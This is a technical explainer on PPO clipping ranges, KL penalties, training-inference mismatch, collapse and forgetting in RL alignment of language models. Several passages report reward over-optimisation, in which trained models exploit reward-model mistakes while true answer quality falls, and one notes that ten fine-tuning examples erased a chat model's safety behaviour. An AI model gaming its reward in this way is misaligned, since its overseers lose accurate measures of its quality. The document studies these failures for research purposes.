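A game score is correct whatever the agent does, but a reward model learns from a limited set of answers, and its scores become unreliable for text unlike them. The argument for a smaller range is that small updates keep the language model producing text that the reward model can still score reliably.

Zheng, Dou and colleagues saw this problem in a 7-billion-parameter model they trained with a basic version of PPO. The reward rose and the training loss converged smoothly, as they would in a successful run, but neither human judges nor GPT-4 found the answers correspondingly better. The answers became longer and more predictable, and they moved outside the range of text on which the reward model was reliable.

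The danger is real, but it depends on how far the model's output is from the text on which the reward model was trained. Zheng, Dou and colleagues therefore limit this distance with the KL penalty, which measures distance from the supervised model. They compared several restraints, including limits on the size of rewards and advantages. All of them kept training stable for a while, but only the KL penalty or an entropy bonus did so over long runs. With the KL penalty, answers improved considerably while the model stayed very close to its starting point.

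A small ε slows the policy's movement toward outputs that the reward model scores unreliably, but it doesn't show where the scores become unreliable. In the number-puzzle experiments, for instance, a small ε didn't stop the policy from exploiting the reward model.

### One score for a whole answer

PPO has to divide the single score for an answer among its tokens. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, point out that the resulting advantages can be very noisy when answers are long. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so if a 300-token solution fails because of one wrong step near the end, the correct steps before it get the same negative advantage as the mistake.

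A small range limits how far one batch of misleading advantages can push the policy. But clipping doesn't depend on whether an advantage is accurate, so a small ε limits useful changes as much as mistaken ones. Larger batches address the errors more directly, since random errors partly cancel when PPO averages over more answers.

Ahmadian and colleagues tested how much this noise matters by varying λ, which controls how heavily the advantages depend on the value model. At λ = 0, a token's advantage comes mostly from the difference between the value model's estimates before and after it, which adds little noise but carries over any error in those estimates. At λ = 1, the advantage uses the rewards the answer went on to receive, which is noisier but less distorted. They tried 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the reward improved with each increase. If noise were the main danger, the reward should have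 fallen as λ rose.

Their answers were short, however. On the dialogue task, average lengths ranged from 16 tokens for PPO to 104 for a method without reinforcement learning. Zheng, Liu and colleagues argue that answers of thousands of tokens behave differently. In their account, the token ratios add noise because each one depends on a single sampled token. The noise builds up over a long answer, and clipping makes it worse. They report that the resulting training collapse is often irreversible, and that going back to an earlier checkpoint and carefully retuning the clipping range did not help.

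Part of their trouble came from using a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. After each gradient step, about 10% of the sub-networks chosen for the same answer changed, which made the token ratios jump. An ordinary model doesn't have this problem, so it may handle long answers better than their experience suggests.

### Low learning rates and the cost of a small range

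Even if all these arguments favour small steps, either a small ε or a low learning rate can produce them. Learning rates in alignment are usually near 10⁻⁶. Ahmadian and colleagues used 10⁻⁶ and Zheng, Dou and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁷, whereas the original PPO paper used 3 × 10⁻⁴ for its robot controllers, 300 to 600 times as high. With the Adam optimiser, each step typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate, so two steps at 10⁻⁶ change it by at most about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

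If steps of this size keep nearly all ratios between 0.9 and 1.1, reducing ε from 0.2 to 0.1 changes very little. Limits are still necessary, because billions of weights change at once and their effects can add up. Some of Qi and colleagues' runs at low learning rates collapsed without a limit on updates.

Where a small range takes effect, it can slow learning, particularly for rare tokens, because the range is proportional to a token's probability. With an ε of 0.1, a token at 0.5 can rise to 0.55 before its gradient vanishes, but a token at 0.001 can rise only to 0.0011. If the rare token rose to the edge of its range every round, it would need 66 rounds to reach 0.5, compared with 35 at an ε of 0.2.

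Qi and colleagues trained a model of 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics, with a lower clipping range of 0.2 and an upper range of 0.28. When they removed clipping for tokens to which the old policy gave a probability below 0.1, the reward rose considerably faster. In the original run, most of the clipped tokens had probabilities below about 0.15, and they often came at points where the model had several plausible ways to continue. A narrower range would probably restrict these rare alternatives further. The comparison tracked only training on mathematics, so it does not show whether the slower learning with clipping would have protected the model's other abilities.

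## How far can a model move when its updates are clipped?

Clipping puts no firm limit on how far a model can move, either on one batch or over a whole run. A token's probability can leave the clipping range while the model trains on a single batch. Even if it stayed inside, the range would move with it from one batch to the next. A smaller ε slows some of this movement but doesn't cap the total distance.

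### What happens on one batch

Suppose the old policy gives a token a probability of 0.30, the token has a positive advantage, and ε is 0.1, so the clipping range is 0.27–0.33. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) points out that the first gradient step is identical to one without clipping, because every ratio of new to old probability is still 1. The size of that step depends on the steepness of the objective and on the optimiser. If it raises the token's logit (the score that the model converts into a probability) by 0.5 and leaves the other logits alone, the probability rises to about 0.41 and the ratio to 1.38. The rise would be just as large with an ε of 0.01.

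At the next step the token's term in the objective is flat, so it has no gradient. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this a lack of corrective gradients. The token's probability can still change, because the optimiser follows the combined gradient of all the other tokens. Wang, He and colleagues prove in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) that this can move the ratio even further from 1. For a token with a positive advantage and a ratio above 1 + ε, this happens after a small step along the gradient of the whole objective if that gradient points in a direction that raises the ratio. For a token with a negative advantage and a ratio below 1 − ε, it happens if the gradient points in a direction that lowers the ratio. In about a million samples from control tasks, the condition held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task.

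This can happen when different samples have similar gradients. If many high-scoring answers in a batch open with the same polite phrase, raising the phrase's probability in one answer tends to raise it in the others. Momentum can have the same effect. Optimisers such as Adam follow a running average of recent gradients, so a token's earlier gradient keeps influencing the weights for several steps after clipping has set its current gradient to zero.

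In InstructGPT's training, clipping was also never affected by the result of an answer's own gradient step, because each answer contributed to only one step.

Clipping has no effect when developers take only one step per batch, because every ratio is still 1 when the step is computed. Lambert writes that developers often run PPO and GRPO this way on language models, and that the KL penalty is then the main limit on how far the model moves. But the ratios equal 1 only if the sampling and training probabilities match. Large systems usually generate answers with one program and train with another, and differences in numerical precision and parallel computation make the probabilities differ slightly even when the weights are identical. If developers take the old probabilities from the program that generated the answers, the ratios start slightly away from 1, and clipping acts partly on numerical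 error. Recomputing the old probabilities with the training program makes the ratios start at 1.

Whether a limit on updates keeps training stable can depend on the probabilities from which changes are measured, as well as on the limit's size. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a stable method should reach nearly 100% accuracy. Their replacement for clipping did so when they measured changes from the probabilities used to write the answers. When they instead used probabilities recomputed by the training program, the mismatch between that program and the one that wrote the answers grew, and performance collapsed.

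### Do the ratios stay inside the range?

Most measurements of PPO's ratios come from simulated robots, and they show ratios far outside the clipping range. Wang and colleagues tested six control tasks with an ε of 0.2, which sets a nominal upper limit of 1.2. The largest ratio exceeded 4 on every task, and on three tasks more than 30% of all ratios fell outside the range.

Choosing a smaller clipping range does not reliably keep the probability ratios inside it. Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, tried several values of ε on a simulated four-legged robot. Performance was best with an ε of 0.1 and a learning rate that fell steadily to zero. Even then, the ratios ranged from about 0.007 to 4.48, and they kept growing with more passes over the same batch. The theory they use gives a meaningful limit on total variation distance only if every ratio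 stays between 0.5 and 2.

The policy as a whole can stay close to the previous one even when some ratios are extreme. Engstrom and colleagues also found that the largest ratios consistently exceeded the limit when they trained a simulated humanoid, but the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed within 0.07, the bound they used for TRPO. They also tested a stripped-down PPO that kept the clipping but dropped extras such as reward scaling and a falling learning rate. Its KL divergence tended to rise throughout training, while that of the full version peaked halfway through and then fell. The same clipping rule can therefore allow quite different updates, depending on the other training settings.

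Engstrom and colleagues conclude that these extras explain most of PPO's advantage over TRPO. Wang and colleagues defend clipping against an earlier version of this criticism. When they widened ε to 0.6 or removed clipping, the largest ratios and KL divergences increased greatly, and training failed on all their tasks. Clipping evidently restrained the policy, even though it didn't keep the ratios inside the range.

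Ratios probably stray less far outside the clipping range in language models, where learning rates are far lower and developers take fewer gradient steps per batch. Actions in the control tasks are also continuous, so the ratio compares probability densities, which can change sharply after a small shift in the preferred action. In Hugging Face's runs of OpenAI's 2019 language-model code, the largest ratio was 1.81, compared with more than 4 on the control tasks. Ahmadian and colleagues saw little clipping in their runs and inferred that the policy changed slowly from one batch to the next. When ratios stay inside the range, the cause may be small steps more than the choice of ε.

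### When the best ratio lies inside the range

For one sample with a positive advantage, the clipped objective reaches its maximum at a ratio of 1 + ε and stays there for every higher ratio. With an ε of 0.2, it has the same value at ratios of 1.2, 5 and 50, so an optimiser that reached the maximum could end up at any of them. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) gives this as the reason clipping can't guarantee a trust region, and suggests adding a KL constraint.

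*The Clipping Function in PPO* (Liu, 2026) shows that the best ratio lies inside the range under certain conditions. One of them is that the same token, after the same text, sometimes has a positive advantage and sometimes a negative one. Suppose the advantage is +1 half the time and −0.5 the other half, with an ε of 0.2. The average objective is then 0.25 at a ratio of 1, rises to 0.30 at 1.2 and falls to 0.10 at 2. It falls beyond 1.2 because the positive advantages stop adding to it while the negative ones keep reducing it. In general, when both signs occur, the best ratio is 1 + ε if the average advantage is positive and 1 − ε if it is negative. In this case ε determines the size of the change, so halving ε halves the change.

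The other condition is a penalty for moving away from the old policy. If the penalty is strictly convex (it curves upwards everywhere) and smallest at a ratio inside the range, the best ratio is inside the range too.

Both results treat each token separately, but the probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to 1. Liu shows that this constraint can make clipping "leaky". If every possible token at some point in the text has a positive advantage, the better tokens can gain probability only if others lose it. The clipped objective doesn't stop the probability ratio of a token with a positive advantage from falling below 1 − ε, so the weaker tokens can leave the clipping range. Adding a constant to every advantage can be enough to cause this.

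Language-model training often fails to meet Liu's conditions. A batch seldom contains the same long text twice, so most tokens in it have only one advantage, with one sign. The usual KL penalty also measures distance from the frozen reference model, whereas Liu's proof uses distance from the old policy. If earlier batches have raised a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.50, the usual penalty is smallest when the probability returns to 0.01. Its ratio to the old policy's probability would then be 0.02, far outside the clipping range. A few small gradient steps may also stop well short of the objective's maximum.

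### Tokens and prompts outside the batch

The objective contains a ratio only for tokens sampled from the old policy. Suppose there are three possible next tokens, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, and the batch contains the one at 0.30. If an update leaves that token's probability unchanged and swaps the other two, its ratio is exactly 1, although half of the total probability has moved. Wang and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one can be infinite while the sampled token's ratio stays inside the clipping range. This happens if the probability of one of the other tokens falls to zero.

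A swap like this would be visible in the ratios if there were many samples from the same point in the text. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt, but they soon diverge, and after that most points have only one sample.

Whole subjects can be missing from a batch as well. If the prompts all ask for advice in English, the objective contains no ratios for French sentences or computer programs, even though the update changes the weights that produce them. A smaller ε may reduce these side effects indirectly, by cutting off the gradients of the English tokens sooner, but no value of ε directly limits changes to the model's French. The usual KL penalty has a similar weakness, because developers compute it on answers to the same prompts.

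Engstrom and colleagues also checked their measurements on situations held out of the training step and found little difference, which is mildly reassuring about new prompts of the same kind. However, the held-out situations came from the same humanoid task, so the check is closer to testing a model trained on English advice with more English advice than to testing its French.

### Rare tokens and common tokens

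Even for tokens in the batch, the ratio is a poor guide to how much probability has moved. Qi and colleagues compare a rare token that becomes more likely with a common token that becomes less likely:

| | Rare token | Common token |
|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| New probability | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Ratio | 100 | 0.808 |
| Change in probability | 0.0099 | 0.19 |
| With ε = 0.2 | outside the range | inside the range |
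| With ε = 0.1 | outside the range | outside the range |

If the rare token has a positive advantage, its gradient vanishes long before its probability reaches 0.01, whether ε is 0.1 or 0.2. The common token's drop from 0.99 to 0.80 is about 19 times as large a change. If the common token has a negative advantage, it still has its full gradient at 0.80 when ε is 0.2, because the ratio of 0.808 is just above the lower limit of 0.8. When ε is 0.1, the lower limit is 0.9, so the gradient vanishes once the probability drops below 0.891.

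One of the better arguments for a narrower range concerns tokens that the model is almost certain about, perhaps because they state a well-known fact. If such a token falls from a probability of 0.99 to 0.80, the probability of writing something else rises from 1% to 20%. The alternatives are together 20 times as likely as before, but most of them won't appear in the batch, so the objective won't include their ratios. At the edge of the narrower range, the probability of writing something else would be about 11%, which is a real improvement but still a large change for one batch.

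Qi and colleagues also have some evidence that reducing the probability of likely tokens is especially harmful. They took a method without clipping, whose training collapsed, and blocked only updates on tokens with a negative advantage whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. These made up no more than 0.5% of all updates, but blocking them stabilised training, while a looser threshold of 0.8 did not. The team suggests that punishing a token the model considers probable can corrupt its internal knowledge. This is plausible, but the experiment tracked the reward on mathematics problems and didn't test other knowledge.

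The result also isn't evidence for a clipping range of 0.1 over 0.2. A token's probability can fall by 0.5 only if its ratio drops to 0.5 or lower. That is outside both ranges, so ordinary clipping would already remove the token's gradient at either setting.

A narrower range slows the learning of rare tokens, and no single ε suits both rare and common ones. *BandPO* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.08. ε would have to be 5 to let that probability rise by 0.4. The upper limit would then have no effect on a token with a probability of 0.8, which can rise by only 0.2 before it reaches 1.

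At the usual settings, the upper limit has no effect on very likely tokens. A token with a probability above about 0.83 can't reach a ratio of 1.2, and one above about 0.91 can't reach 1.1. Narrowing the range therefore does little to stop very likely tokens from becoming more likely. It mainly restricts decreases in the probability of likely tokens and increases in that of unlikely ones. Unlikely tokens also have the noisiest ratios when the programs used for generation and training compute different probabilities, so some may cross the limit without any real change in the policy. Qi and colleagues' replacement rule avoids these problems by limiting an estimate of how much probability has moved.

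### Drift over many batches

Even perfect enforcement of the range on every batch wouldn't limit the model's total drift, because the range moves with the old policy. After n batches, the probability of a token that starts at 0.01 can be as high as

0.01 × (1 + ε)ⁿ

until it approaches 1. A falling token is multiplied by 1 − ε each time instead. The table shows how many batches some large changes take if the token moves to the edge of its range every time.

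| Change in probability | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.90 | 7 | 12 | 111 |
| 0.01 to 0.50 | 22 | 42 | 394 |
| 0.99 to 0.50 | 4 | 7 | 68 |
| 0.99 to 0.01 | 21 | 44 | 458 |

InstructGPT's run had about 500 batches, enough for every change in the table even with an ε of 0.01. To keep the token that starts at a probability of 0.01 below 0.50 for the whole run, ε would have to be less than about 0.008. Halving the clipping range from 0.2 to 0.1 roughly doubles the number of batches needed, but the model can still reach the same probabilities.

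Total variation distance leads to the same conclusion. If every ratio stays within ε of 1, the next-token distribution after a given text moves by at most ε/2 per batch. These distances can add up across batches, and the largest possible total variation distance is 1. After 10 batches with an ε of 0.2, or 20 with an ε of 0.1, the bound therefore no longer limits how far the distribution can move.

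In practice, a token's probability rarely changes this fast. To rise on every batch, it needs consistently positive advantages, and a token with probability 0.01 appears in only about one of every hundred samples from that point in the text. Its advantage also tends to shrink as the token becomes more common, because the expected score already reflects it.

A model can drift far without any update reaching the edge of the clipping range. In Hugging Face's rerun of OpenAI's code, the probability ratios had a standard deviation of about 0.028. A token whose probability rose by 2.8% on every batch would go from 0.01 to 0.50 in about 140 batches, while its ratio stayed well inside a clipping range of 0.1. If moves of the same size went up and down at random, 500 of them would typically change the token's probability by less than a factor of two. So the total drift depends heavily on how consistently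 the reward pushes in one direction, which ε does not affect.

If forgetting depends on total drift, the KL penalty is a more direct safeguard than clipping, because it penalizes distance from the reference model and the clipped objective does not. InstructGPT's penalty subtracted 0.02 times the logarithm of the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the reference model. For a token that has risen from 0.01 to 0.50, the penalty is about 0.08 each time the model generates it, whether the rise took 22 batches or 400.

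## How can a badly controlled update damage what a model already knows?

A bad update can damage abilities it wasn't meant to change, because the same weights produce all of a model's answers. The altered model then generates the next batch of answers it trains on, so mistakes can grow. In one documented run, this ruined a model within 30 steps. There is less evidence that such updates erase knowledge, and in several experiments brief retraining restored abilities that had seemed lost.

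### One change reaches many answers

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, use a very small network to work out how learning one fact disturbs others. Each fact has a key, a vector that represents its subject, and the network has to turn the key into the right answer. When the network learns new facts, its internal representation of each old fact moves as well:

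movement of an old fact = − average over the new facts of (overlap between the two keys × error on the new fact)

Keys that have little in common overlap only slightly, and the pushes mostly cancel. But if the keys are similar and the errors point the same way, the pushes add up and move all the old facts together.

The team then saw this happen in a larger network. They trained it on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, whose answers came from different halves of a list. Next they trained it on biographies of new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of set A fell to 12% before the network had learned half of the new facts. When the new answers came from both halves, recall of the old facts fell only slowly.

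Alignment could plausibly cause the same kind of shift, since a reward model tends to give higher scores to the same features, such as length or politeness, in answers to many prompts. But Palit and colleagues used supervised training on facts, so their experiments don't test this.

The size of a change in the weights also does not reliably predict its effect. Zheng, Dou and colleagues point out that a slight change can alter performance drastically, which is why trust-region methods measure changes in probabilities instead.

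### Where a penalised token's probability goes

Suppose a model has written "The capital of Australia is" and continues with "Canberra", but the full answer scores badly because it is rude. GRPO gives "Canberra" the same negative advantage as the rude words, which pushes its probability down. Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to 1, the probability of some other tokens has to rise.

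If a gradient step acts directly on the logits, it lowers the penalised token's logit by s × (1 − its probability), where s is the strength of the step. Every other token's logit rises by s × its own probability. The table uses s = 2.

| Next token | Before | After penalising "Canberra" | After penalising "Melbourne" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.90 | 0.871 | 0.985 |
| Sydney | 0.06 | 0.080 | 0.012 |
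| Melbourne | 0.03 | 0.038 | 0.001 |
| All others together | 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.002 |

Penalising "Canberra" raises the probability of "Sydney" most, because "Sydney" was already the most likely alternative. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) describes how, in general, a single negative update moves probability towards the alternatives that the current model already makes likely. Often these are reasonable substitutes. But when the model already knows the right answer and the update penalises it, every alternative is wrong, and all of them become more likely.

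Penalising the unlikely "Melbourne" instead raises the probability of "Canberra" and cuts that of "Sydney" by four-fifths, although the update didn't penalise "Sydney". *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and explains that it is stronger when the penalised token is less likely. It does no harm here, but it removes variety when several continuations are equally good. *SPS* (2026) describes the same effect in reinforcement learning on language models, where probability gradually concentrates on the most likely token.

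A single step doesn't determine the outcome of a whole run. If polite answers containing "Canberra" score well in the same batch, their positive advantages offset the penalty. *Understanding Negative Learning* also warns against extrapolating from one negative update to training that mixes rewards and penalties.

### The damaged model writes the next batch

Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it writes itself, whereas supervised training uses fixed examples that are still available after a bad update. If an update makes the correct answer "Canberra" rare, few answers in the next batch will contain it, so the reward has little chance to reinforce it. Clipping doesn't undo the damage, because the next clipping range is centred on the damaged probabilities.

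*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a model with 14 billion parameters was learning to fix bugs in whole software projects, with a reward only for success. It almost always failed, and GRPO gives every answer in a group an advantage of zero when they all fail, so the few successes dominated the training. In a group of 16 with one success, for example, the success has an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure about −0.26.

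Within 30 steps, the model's entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 and its answers shrank to about four tokens, although the task required several lines of code. The program kept running and the loss kept changing, so the failure didn't look like a crash. *What Broke & Why* attributes the collapse to the combination of an all-or-nothing reward, a low success rate and a clipping range of the same width in both directions. One run isn't enough to tell how much each factor contributed.

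The decline can also follow real progress. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), models learned from their own Python solutions, which a program graded, and their performance rose and then collapsed. The experiments used a single model family and REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO, and the paper doesn't claim that the pattern is universal.

### When the sampling and training software disagree

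Even when the weights are undamaged, small numerical differences between the sampling and training programs can start this kind of decline. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, where a tiny difference can send a token through different sub-networks.

In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) blame the mismatch on the number format. Most developers use BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. In FP16, which uses the same amount of memory, it is about 1.001. Rounding errors compound over a long answer, and the team found that the mismatch for whole answers was about 24 times smaller with FP16.

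The test used 1,460 solvable mathematics problems. To select them, the researchers had the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a small relative of DeepSeek-R1, answer each problem in a larger collection 40 times, and kept those it solved 20% to 80% of the time. With BF16 and an upper clipping range of 0.28, GRPO peaked at 73% in one software library and 84% in another, then collapsed. With FP16, even a simple method without clipping reached about 99%.

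The mismatch grew before each collapse. Eventually, even though both programs used identical weights, one gave some tokens a probability near 1 while the other gave them a probability near 0. Qi, Liu and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the mismatch as an early warning of collapse.

Researchers disagree about whether better numerical precision is enough to prevent collapse. In *Beyond Precision* (2026), FP16 runs collapsed much like BF16 runs, and adjusting the learning rate according to answer length stabilised them. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared training with a setup that had no mismatch between training and inference, and found that small numerical disagreements can cause collapse by themselves. Both findings could be right if rounding errors start the instability and the size of the update steps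 determines whether it grows. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), an engineering report, sets out a step-by-step procedure for tracing and repairing the problem.

### Which updates cause the collapse?

Qi, Zhou and colleagues used the same model and the same 1,460 problems in their 2026 stability experiments. In each round, the model wrote eight answers to each of 64 problems, and the team took four gradient steps on those answers. They kept BF16 so that numerical problems would show up. They wanted to know whether training still needs a limit on updates at the very low learning rates typical of language models, around 10⁻⁶, and which updates cause the damage.

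| Limit on updates | Change measured from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | collapse |
| None, but no token's ratio counts for more than 3 | – | earlier collapse |
| Clipping, with a lower range of 0.2 and an upper range of 0.28 | recomputed probabilities | collapse |
| Replacement for clipping, based on KL divergence | sampling probabilities | stable, near 100% |
| Replacement for clipping, based on KL divergence | recomputed probabilities | collapse |
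| Block only drops of 0.5 or more in a penalised token's probability | sampling probabilities | stable |
| Block only drops of 0.8 or more | sampling probabilities | collapse |
| Block only drops of 0.5 or more | recomputed probabilities | collapse |

"Sampling probabilities" come from the program that wrote the answers, and "recomputed probabilities" from the training program.

The first rows show that a low learning rate alone was not enough. Without a limit, the mismatch built up over many small steps until performance collapsed. The reward also became more erratic as the share of harmful updates rose, although that share never exceeded 0.5%.

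The Canberra example shows how these updates could corrupt the model's knowledge, as the team suggests, but the team didn't measure whether they do. A model can stop solving mathematics problems without losing any facts.

The last row of the table suggests another explanation. The "drop" in a token's probability is the sampling program's original probability minus the training program's current one. A drop of 0.5 can therefore mean that training has made the token less likely, or that the two programs' calculations differ numerically. If the learned drops were the whole problem, blocking them should also have worked with recomputed probabilities, which exclude the numerical difference. It didn't, so that difference was probably a large part of what made these updates harmful.

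If developers measure the ratio from recomputed probabilities, they cannot detect the disagreement by adjusting ε.

### Four failures that are easy to confuse

Researchers use "collapse" and "forgetting" loosely for four different problems. The reward alone isn't enough to distinguish them, because it may keep rising in three of the four.

| Failure | Reward during training | How to recognise it |
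|---|---|---|
| Training collapse | falls suddenly and doesn't recover | answers become garbled, repetitive or extremely short |
| Forgetting | may keep rising | scores fall on tests of abilities that the reward doesn't measure |
| Over-optimisation of a flawed reward | keeps rising | people or independent tests rate the answers lower |
| Loss of variety | may keep rising | repeated answers to the same prompt become alike, and entropy falls |

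Training collapse is the easiest kind of damage to notice. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026), models were trained to call software tools by writing special markers around each request. As training went on, fragments of these markers appeared more and more often in ordinary sentences.

Over-optimisation is harder to see, because the model is getting better at what the reward model measures. Qi, Zhou and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter assistant against a reward model, using their replacement for clipping. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an independent test of answer quality, rose from 59.4% before training to 80.9% at step 150. After that, its results on the test declined, even though its reward rose from about 51 at step 150 to 70 at step 450. The assistant had begun to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and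 better control of each update didn't prevent this.

Zheng, Dou and colleagues recommend monitoring three quantities besides the reward: the KL divergence from the supervised model, the length of the answers, and perplexity, which rises as the model assigns lower probability to its own text. All three changed markedly when their model began to exploit its reward model.

The usual checks can all miss a loss of variety in a model's answers. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that the reward can improve and the KL divergence can level off while each individual answer still scores well. Detecting the problem requires comparing many answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward naturally concentrates a model on a few outcomes, even with careful tuning. If so, smaller updates would slow the loss of variety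 without removing its cause.

In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) studied late collapses in GRPO-style training. They used prompts to probe which reasoning strategies a model could still use, and found that distinct strategies became increasingly inaccessible. This loss of variety may also cause the model to fail at problems that need one of the missing strategies.

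Researchers have to test for forgetting separately, using tasks unrelated to the reward. Ouyang and colleagues found losses in reading comprehension and translation this way.

### Is a forgotten ability erased or only hidden?

A low test score can mean that the model has lost the knowledge, or that it still has the knowledge but no longer uses it when asked. One way to find out is to retrain the model briefly on part of the old material and test it on the rest. If it recovers facts that were not in the retraining material, those facts were still stored in its weights.

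In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied forgetting using invented biographies. They taught a model facts about 100,000 people and trained it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To test whether the facts were lost, they retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the copy taken at step 150 and to 96% for the one taken at the end of training. Almost all of the facts had survived, so accuracy had fallen mainly because the model stopped using them to answer questions.

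A similar pattern appeared in safety training. Training a Llama 2 chat model on ten examples that changed its identity reduced its safety score from 100% to 0%, and training it on ten examples of refusals restored the score to about 99%. This is weaker evidence that the original behaviour had survived, because refusing is simple enough that ten examples might teach it from scratch.

Palit and colleagues did not need to retrain a network on old facts to find knowledge it still held but failed to recall. When recall of set A was at its lowest, 12%, the network still ranked the right answer first among the answers in A's half for 86% of the facts. Recall partly recovered by itself as training on the new people continued.

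They also tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on real facts it already knew. After 80 steps of training on facts about invented people, its recall dropped from 87% to 28%. They then removed only the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix, and recall rose to 77%. Removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. When the new facts were about real products, recall of the old facts kept falling, to 55% after 400 steps, but the same edit raised it to 79%.

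A hidden ability is still lost to users, who can't retrain the model before asking a question. Developers can restore it only after they notice it is missing.

Some of the loss in these experiments lasted. Besides the shared shift that hid the old facts all at once, Palit and colleagues found small changes specific to each fact. These built up slowly, and nothing in the training reversed them. A higher learning rate made the sudden drop deeper, but much of that drop was reversible.

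None of these recovery experiments used PPO, so alignment may not follow the same pattern. If it does, smaller updates would mostly reduce the sudden loss, which is the easier kind to repair. The lasting loss accumulates over many steps, and a clipping range that resets with every batch puts no limit on it.

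## How much general ability has been lost in alignment training?

Measured losses range from nothing to about 20 points on a single test. Scores for reading comprehension, translation and common sense have fallen most, while scores on broad knowledge tests often barely change. Some models improve at mathematics or programming.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) measures the alignment tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards, so the result depends on which earlier model is used. Comparing with the fine-tuned model isolates the effects of reinforcement learning, while using the pretrained model also includes those of supervised fine-tuning. In either case, a model may score lower only because it words its answers differently.

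### InstructGPT's losses

Ouyang and colleagues tested their InstructGPT models on public benchmarks with zero-shot prompts, which contained only the task, and few-shot prompts, which also included some solved examples. In SQuAD, DROP and QuAC, the model answers questions about a passage, and in HellaSwag it picks the most plausible continuation of a text. The table shows scores out of 100 for the models with 175 billion parameters.

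| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised model | PPO | PPO with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD, few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC, zero-shot | 42.6 | 45.2 | 34.5 | 41.6 |
| QuAC, few-shot | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English, zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
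| French to English, few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The plain PPO model scored below GPT-3 on every row, by as much as 20.6 points on zero-shot SQuAD. An ε of 0.2 and a KL penalty together didn't prevent these losses. Ouyang and colleagues report no runs with a smaller ε, so we can't tell from their results whether 0.1 would have done better.

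The difference between the PPO and supervised columns doesn't measure PPO's share of the loss, because PPO started from a different supervised model. The model in the supervised column was trained on the contractors' answers for 16 epochs, while PPO's starting model was trained on them for only two, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. The supervised column does show that fine-tuning alone can reduce general ability, since that model lost 11.7 points on zero-shot DROP without any reinforcement learning.

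Other scores rose. On RTE, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the zero-shot score was 56.3 for GPT-3 and 70.4 for the PPO model, although the test has only 277 questions. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 25% to 75%. The contractors looked for truthfulness, among other qualities, so this gain reflects the purpose of the training more than an improvement in general ability.

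### What the pretraining data recovered

To reduce the losses, the team kept training the model on ordinary web text during PPO. For each small portion of a batch, they computed the PPO gradient and then a second gradient for predicting the web text, and added the two together. The combined objective was

average of (reward − β × log-ratio to the reference model) + γ × average log-probability of the pretraining text

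Here β is the KL coefficient, and γ, the weight of the pretraining gradients, is set to 27.8. Training used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model generated, which doubled the training time.

As the last column of the table shows, few-shot SQuAD recovered completely and HellaSwag ended up above GPT-3. Translation regained about 10 of the 13 to 15 points it had lost. Zero-shot DROP hardly recovered and remained 12 points below GPT-3.

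Part of that remaining gap may come from the form of the answers. DROP uses an F1 score, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and a short expected one. If the expected answer is "25 to 44" and the model writes "The second-largest group was people aged 25 to 44", only three of its nine words match, and a simple F1 score would be 50 out of 100. Solved examples in the prompt show the model which form to use. With these examples, the model trained on the mixture came within 2 points of GPT-3 on DROP, so it had kept most of the ability. The plain PPO model was still 7.5 points behind with examples, which is better evidence of a real loss.

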